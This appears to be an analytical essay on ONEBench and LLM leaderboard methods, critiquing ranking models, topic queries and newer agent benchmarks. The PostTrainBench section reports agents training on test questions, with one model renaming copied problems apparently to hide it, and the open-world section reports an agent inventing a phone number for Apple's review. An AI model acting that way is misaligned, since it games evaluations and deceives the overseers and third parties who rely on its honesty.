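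A bigger problem is that the test treats average scores as the "ground truth", although the group wants to replace them. Ghosh and colleagues call this suboptimal but say there is no alternative with real data. A tau of 0.99 is reassuring, since a method that scrambled a sensible leaderboard would be hard to trust. A tau of 0.64 could mean that the method made mistakes or that it corrected mistakes in the average-score ranking. A more informative test would hold out some samples and check which ranking better predicts how models compare on them. This would not require knowing the true ranking.

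### Results with missing data

Ghosh and colleagues also removed data at random, first whole samples and then individual results, and ranked the models again. Agreement with the original leaderboards stayed about the same until 95% of the data were gone. They conclude that ONEBench could reduce the amount of evaluation needed by up to a factor of 20.

They repeated the test on simulated data, for which they knew the true ranking. They gave 100 imaginary systems evenly spaced abilities and added random noise to produce 1,000 measurements, some numerical, some pass-or-fail and some pairwise. With 50%, 95% and 99% of the results missing, tau was 0.99, 0.95 and 0.89, compared with 0.92, 0.88 and 0.83 for LMArena's method.

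These results support the claim that the method handles missing results, but both tests were fairly easy. The simulated noise followed a Gumbel distribution, which produces exactly the rankings that the Plackett-Luce model assumes, and real results may not fit that model as well. The gaps were random, whereas in a real pool a leaderboard typically has results for one group of models on all its samples and none for other models. The leaderboard comparisons also cover one leaderboard at a time, so they don't show how well ONEBench ranks models from different leaderboards against each other, which is the main reason to build a shared pool.

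When no results are missing, plain averages rank models at least as well as Plackett-Luce. Bowyer and colleagues chose a tenth of the questions from each of seven benchmarks, gave all of them to every model under test, and tried to recover the ranking on the full benchmarks. With their best selection of questions, Plackett-Luce reached a tau of 0.806 and the plain average 0.825. With another selection, the figures were 0.735 and 0.760. They consider this consistent with ONEBench's different purpose, since its method has little to add when no results are missing. That seems fair, but it means the case for the method depends on how well it handles realistic gaps in the results.

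Another way to handle gaps is to predict the missing scores. BenchPress, the method from *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, used a model's scores on five benchmarks to predict its scores on the others, with a median error of 3.93 points. This keeps the scores themselves, but it works with whole benchmarks, so it cannot build a new test from individual samples.

### The shape of the noise

Painsky (2026), in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, objects that the Plackett-Luce model assumes a specific probability structure that most comparisons don't have. For example, if the competitors' results vary independently according to normal distributions with different means, no set of strengths gives the right probabilities. Painsky uses a weighted count of each algorithm's first places, second places and so on to estimate how likely it is to come first on a new dataset. With ten datasets, a cautious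 version that uses only the top two places gives each first place 21 times the weight of a second place.

The objection is weaker for ONEBench because ONEBench reports the order of the models, and a wrong noise model can get that order right even if it distorts the predicted probabilities. Painsky's alternative would also be hard to apply to single samples, because dozens of models can answer the same question correctly and tie for first place.

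### Objections from voting theory

Ghosh and colleagues concede that their method can break two rules that voting theorists consider desirable. One is pairwise majority consistency. If most samples favour A over B, B over C and A over C, the final ranking should be A, B, C. Here is a case where it isn't:

| Ranking | Number of samples |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50 |
| A, C, B | 1 |
| B, C, A | 49 |

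Model A beats models B and C on 51 of 100 samples each, and B beats C on 99. The majority order is therefore A, B, C. But when every pair is compared equally often, the pairwise method ranks models by their total wins. B has 148, A has 102 and C has 50, so B comes first.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants. Model A is the best on 51 samples and the worst on the other 49, while B comes last on only one, so many users would prefer B.

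The example is more damaging to another of the paper's claims, that other models don't affect the relative ranking of two models. Ghosh and colleagues use this claim to justify ranking from incomplete results. But if C leaves the pool, A beats B by 51 to 49 and moves into first place. The claim is true of the probabilities in the Plackett-Luce model, which is why C's strength made no difference to A's chance of beating B in the earlier example, but not of strengths estimated from results that don't fit the model.

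When every model has a right-or-wrong result on every sample, the majority order is always the same as the order of average accuracy. This is because the number of samples that only model A solves, minus the number that only model B solves, equals the difference in their total correct answers. Averages are therefore enough to ensure majority consistency in this case.

The second rule is separability. If model A ranks above model B in each of two sets of samples, it should also rank above B in the combined set. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by randomly splitting each leaderboard's data in half, five times over, and checking the pairs of models that had the same order in both halves. Their method and LMArena's always kept that order in the combined ranking, while Elo kept it in 83% to 96% of cases. They conclude that violations of separability don't arise in practice. But random halves of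 the same data are very similar, so violations are least likely in this test. Combining a law benchmark with a biology benchmark that tested different models would be a harder test, and closer to what ONEBench is for.

Majority preferences can also form cycles. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated metrics as voters on the 57 subjects of the general-knowledge test MMLU. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of the three metrics (accuracy, speed and output length). They found such cycles in 51 subjects. Three conflicting metrics produce cycles more easily than thousands of samples would, so ONEBench may have far fewer. But its method always returns an orderly ranking, so users would not notice a cycle in the underlying results. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* warns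 that forcing strongly cyclic results into one set of scores can distort the ranking.

Ghosh and colleagues consider it a strength that every sample counts equally, but this gives large datasets a great deal of influence on the overall ranking. Excluding the chat comparisons, MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, supply about two-thirds of the samples in ONEBench-LLM, while the medical dataset supplies about 3%. In a pool open to anyone, someone could change the overall ranking by contributing thousands of near-identical samples. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in Elo-based ratings, where redundant data can reinforce biases.

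### One strength for each model

Plackett-Luce gives each model a single strength for all tasks. If one model is best at mathematics and another at law, their chances of winning depend on the subject. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) points out that in such cases there may be no single set of Bradley-Terry scores that matches the models' overall win rates.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows how a ranking can fail a large minority of users. Suppose 60% of users rank six models from a to f, and the other 40% rank them from f to a. The Bradley-Terry ranking is a, b, c, d, e, f, so a user from the second group who tries the top three gets the three models they like least. Haghtalab and colleagues propose that no more than 1/k of users should prefer the same outside model to every model in the top k. Here, 40% prefer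 f to all of the top three, which is over the limit of a third. Their method does better than Bradley-Terry in simulations with LMArena data, but they prove only a much weaker limit. Even for choosing a single top group, that limit is about 16/k, which for a top ten is more than 100% of users and so rules nothing out.

Their example concerns people with different tastes, but it applies equally if 60% of a pool's samples test reading and 40% test programming. Ghosh and colleagues recognise that one ranking can hide important differences, so they let users request a separate ranking for a topic. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) offers a compromise in which each model has one general ability and a separate ability for each domain. It reports more reliable rankings than competing methods on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

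How much a single strength score leaves out depends on which questions are in the pool. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, analysed the answers of 100 language models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It estimates several abilities for each model and works out which of them each question depends on, without using information about what the benchmarks are meant to measure. The analysis found two main abilities, general reasoning and safety, and Ai2 found the same two when it repeated the analysis. Scores on all six reasoning benchmarks, which cover areas such as science and mathematics, correlated closely with the general reasoning ability (0.67 to 0.97).

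This suggests that one strength score per model may be a reasonable summary of ONEBench-LLM, which consists mostly of knowledge and reasoning questions. It would work less well if the pool also included many tests of safety, one of the criteria Bethge wants evaluation to cover. WMDP, for instance, tests for dangerous knowledge, and models score higher if they lack it or refuse to share it. Its scores correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning, so in a pool like ONEBench its samples would tend to lower the ranking of models that other samples raise.

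Ai2's models all date from March 2025 or earlier, and a different set of benchmarks might reveal different abilities. Using more than one ability didn't improve every result. BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of unseen answers, compared with 70% for a simpler method based on each model's overall score. But plain average scores worked slightly better for ranking models by how well they would do on unseen questions.

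## What makes an evaluation open-ended

Bethge's paragraph on evaluation and the full name of ONEBench both use the word "open-ended", which can mean several things. It can mean that the pool of test samples keeps growing, that users rather than the benchmark's makers choose which ability to compare models on, or that a task has no fixed top score, such as making a program run as fast as possible. An evaluation can be open-ended in one of these ways but not the others. For example, a pool could keep growing but contain only multiple-choice questions.

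Lifelong evaluation measures fixed models with a test that keeps changing. It is easy to confuse with the evaluation of lifelong learning, which follows a model that keeps changing.

### Rankings on request

Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a biochemist who wants a language model to help design antibody experiments. An overall ranking based on law, mathematics and everyday reasoning is of little use for choosing one. With ONEBench, the biochemist can enter a capability query, such as "antibodies" or "immunology", and get a ranking of models for that topic.

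The system first searches by meaning. A small language model turns the query and every sample into vectors, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for texts with similar meanings. The closeness of a query q to a sample x is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

similarity = (q · x) / (|q| × |x|)

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. ONEBench takes the closest samples above a threshold. The threshold is 0.3 in the language pool and 0.7 in the pool with images, which uses a different model to produce the vectors. This method can find a question about vaccines that never mentions antibodies.

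The biochemist can also filter the samples by their labels, for instance to keep only multiple-choice questions. The group labels samples in advance only by task, such as question answering or captioning. Users could ask about any topic, so the group relies on the search to find samples by topic.

ONEBench then ranks the models on the remaining samples with the Plackett-Luce model, which it also uses for the overall ranking. It doesn't run any model again, so a query takes very little compute. But it can rank only models that someone has already tested on those samples. The medical dataset in ONEBench-LLM comes from HELM alone, so models that appear only on the Open LLM Leaderboard have no results on it.

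To check the search, expert annotators reviewed the samples it found for 40 topics in the language pool and 50 in the image pool, ranging from neuroscience to the iPad, and removed the wrong ones. Mean average precision was 0.85 for language and 0.73 for images. This measure is calculated by taking the share of relevant results up to and including each relevant sample in the list, then averaging those shares. If a search returns four samples and only the first and third are relevant, the shares are 1 and 2/3, which gives 0.83 even though half the samples are off topic. A score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that 85% of the samples are relevant. It also doesn't measure how many relevant samples the search missed.

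Even a perfect search would find samples on the biochemist's topic that might not test the skills the job requires. For example, one sample shown by Ghosh and colleagues is a question about which strain of flu was dominant in 2010. A model that knows such facts may still be bad at planning an experiment.

### Specialization or different sources

Topic rankings are useful only if they differ from the overall ranking for a good reason. Ghosh and colleagues retrieved samples for the 40 language topics and measured how closely each topic's ranking agreed with the overall one. They did the same for random samples from the whole pool. The table gives the average Kendall's tau.

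| Number of samples | Random samples | Samples on one topic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

A ranking based on 100 samples from one topic orders about 16% of model pairs differently from the overall ranking. A ranking based on 100 random samples does so for about 11% of pairs, so much of the disagreement comes from the small sample size. The group also observed that the top models vary a lot between queries, but much of that variation has the same cause, since the top five would also vary between small random sets.

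Ghosh and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to specialization: some models are better at some subjects than their overall rank suggests. But the samples for a topic may also come from fewer datasets. A search for a legal term, for instance, probably returns many questions from the pool's one legal dataset. Each dataset has its own question format, scoring rule and set of tested models, and any of these could change the ranking even if no model were a specialist.

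The results for 10,000 samples give some support to this second explanation. That is more than a tenth of ONEBench-LLM, even counting its chat comparisons, and the pool can hardly contain that many questions on a topic as narrow as the Coriolis effect. Many of the retrieved samples must be only loosely related to the topic, yet the gap is still 0.07, compared with 0.10 for the smaller sets. Specialization could still explain part of the gap, because the samples may share a broad field such as physics.

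A fairer comparison would use random samples from the same datasets in the same proportions. If these also gave a tau of 0.68, the topic would have made no difference. Some specialization seems likely, but it may be modest, since Ai2 found that scores on six reasoning benchmarks all follow one general ability.

### Who chooses the test

Ghosh and colleagues say ONEBench's most important feature is its potential to "democratize evaluation". They mean that people with different interests can choose the tests that suit them and contribute their own samples and results, so no single group decides what to test.

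The claim is more convincing for choosing tests than for making them. A user can query the pool without a research budget, which is an improvement over a fixed leaderboard. But apart from the chat comparisons, users of the language pool choose among questions that researchers have written. Someone who adds 100 questions about antibodies must also run many models on them before the questions can affect a ranking, which takes money and technical skill.

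A growing pool also makes results harder to reproduce, because the same query can give a different ranking a month later. Ghosh and colleagues answer that users can make a ranking reproducible by listing its samples, since each sample has a unique identifier and the search always works the same way. Users would also have to fix the list of models, because adding a third model can reverse the order of two others. Fixing both lists creates a static benchmark again. It is easier to replace than most, but developers can tune their models to its published samples, as they can with any other test.

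### Tasks with no fixed top score

Bethge has since co-written two benchmarks that test agents, models that can use tools and run code on their own. One, AlgoTune, appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 and tests whether models can write faster programs. Its 154 tasks come from fields such as mathematics and physics and include file compression and encryption. As Epoch AI describes the procedure, the model edits, runs and times its code within a fixed budget for each task. The test keeps the fastest version that still gives correct answers on held-out cases and compares it with a reference program from a popular software library. A program that takes half as long as the reference has a speedup of 2.

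The overall score is the harmonic mean of the speedups s₁ to sₙ:

score = n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ)

If a model makes one program 100 times faster and leaves another unchanged, the ordinary average speedup is 50.5, but the harmonic mean is only 1.98. If half of the programs get no faster, the score stays below 2, however much the others speed up. The formula sets no maximum, but a model can keep raising its score only by speeding up nearly every program, and each program's minimum running time limits how much faster it can get.

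*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes AlgoTune's main result as moderate speedups without algorithmic innovations. This result is for models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

AlgoTune's tasks are fixed, like those of any static benchmark. Only its score is open-ended, and that depends on how the score is recorded. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *AlgoTune*, an entry in a collection of sample-level results, a model scores 1 for a speedup of at least 1.0 and 0 for anything less. These binary scores suit a method like Sort and Search, but a program that only matches the reference scores the same as one that is 50 times faster. Scores recorded this way could saturate while speedups were still rising.

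The other new benchmark is PostTrainBench, which appeared in 2026 at ICML, another machine learning conference. It tests whether agents can do post-training, which turns a base model into a useful assistant. Each agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark, web access and ten hours on one GPU. It may use any method, and any data except the target's test questions. The four base models and seven targets make 28 combinations.

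The overall score is a weighted average of the trained models' results on the seven targets. The weight of each target is proportional to:

1 / (score of the official models − score of the base models)

The official models are the versions that the developers themselves trained to follow instructions. With these weights, matching the official models adds about 6.2 points on any of the seven targets, however large or small the gap is.

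In the March 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent, scoring 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official ones. Agents sometimes beat the developers on a single target. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling (writing correct commands for other software), while Google's own version scored 67%. Google, however, was training a general assistant rather than preparing for one test.

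So far, the benchmark has mostly measured whether agents can fix basic failures. About 60% of Opus 4.6's gain over the base models came from two targets, function calling and GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gives 25%. The average on function calling rose from 1.5% to 75.9%. On GPQA, the base models scored only 8.5%, largely because they often failed to answer in the required format, and the agent raised this to 25.5%. Rank and colleagues expect that teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers is enough to reach an overall score of about 30%. Base models scored 18.1% without any training when their prompts included a few worked examples.

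PostTrainBench leaves the method open, but its score is a percentage and its targets are existing static benchmarks. Agents may run the target test as often as they like during the ten hours. The group warns about this kind of repeated tuning in its argument for lifelong benchmarks. Some agents also trained on the test questions. An automated audit flagged 23 cases among five agents, 12 of them in Opus 4.6's 84 runs. In one case, Opus 4.6 copied test problems and changed the function names, apparently to hide the copying. A flagged run gets the base model's score.

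Developers are also starting to tune their methods to PostTrainBench. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that improved results on it by giving agents a more structured workflow. *TrainExplorer* (2026) presents another such system and tests it on the same 28 combinations, alongside newer agents such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Rank and colleagues plan to replace the targets as they saturate and bring in newer base models. That should keep the test useful, but it is closer to the usual practice of replacing old benchmarks with harder ones than to a growing pool.

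### Models that keep learning

Bethge Lab now describes its subject as "agents that get better with use" and says it studies how AI systems keep learning after deployment. Its selected publications include AlgoTune and PostTrainBench, in which an agent improves a program or a smaller model. Neither directly measures whether the agent itself keeps learning, for example whether it does its tenth task better because of what it learned from the first nine.

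ONEBench and Sort and Search don't measure it either. Both reuse a model's stored results, which makes sense only if the model stays the same. An agent that learns from use would need new results at every stage.

Comparing those stages is difficult. Suppose an agent scores 60% in January and 70% in June. If the samples were the same, the agent may have remembered them. If they were different, the June samples may have been easier. With a large pool, researchers could draw a fresh random set each time and never reuse a sample. But they would have to keep part of the pool fixed and draw both sets from the samples that were already there in January, since later additions could change the pool's difficulty.

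### Checking the samples themselves

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, the paper behind the OpenEval archive, doesn't cite ONEBench, although both projects reuse results from HELM. The archive has grown to over 160,000 samples and 444 models, but each dataset has results from only 11 to 252 models. Anyone ranking models from it therefore faces the same problem of missing results that ONEBench tries to handle.

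The paper mainly examines whether benchmark questions measure what their makers intended. One check is to correlate models' results on a question with their total scores on the rest of the benchmark. For some MMLU questions, the correlation was near zero or negative. A negative correlation means that models with higher scores on the rest of the benchmark tended to do worse on that question. Another check groups questions by which models get them right. On bAbI's simple deduction test, where models work out which animal another animal fears, the groups largely matched the correct answers. Nearly all the questions with the answer "wolf" fell into one group, and all those with the answer "sheep" fell into another. The models' results therefore seem to depend on which animals they tend to name as well as on deduction.

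This is a problem for a pool that finds samples by their wording. If the bAbI questions were added to ONEBench, a search for "deduction" could easily return them, and each would count as a full vote. The pool needs a way to remove bad samples as well as add new ones. But removing every question on which strong models do badly would go too far, because some may show a real weakness or test something different, such as safety.

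Publishing samples and answers could also increase contamination. According to the paper, developers can filter known test questions out of their training data, and outsiders can check whether they did. It also suggests keeping some samples private or releasing them after a delay. An open pool could delay release too, but until the samples were public, users would have to trust whoever held them.

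### A few long tasks

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that automated benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI systems can do. Benchmarks can overstate ability because developers can train on any task precise enough to be scored automatically. They can understate it because an agent may fail at a minor obstacle that a person could quickly clear, such as a check that it is human. The researchers want to supplement benchmarks with open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts a few long, realistic tasks. People may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, and researchers study the record of what the agent did instead of relying on a single score.

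In their first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The record also showed that it had made up a phone number for Apple's review process. The experiment cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved the app. Developing the app cost only $25.

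Adding more short samples would not replace such a test. Suppose publishing an app takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. It would average 95% on samples that tested each step separately, but if it couldn't correct its mistakes, it would complete the whole task only 36% of the time. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, but the short samples would not show how many.

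Open-world evaluations are poor at ranking models, which is ONEBench's purpose. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that with so few runs, chance can matter more than the difference between two agents, and that a single success is little evidence of reliability. They still consider benchmarks useful. ONEBench could include the app task if several agents attempted it, but the result would be one among tens of thousands, with the same weight as a single exam question.
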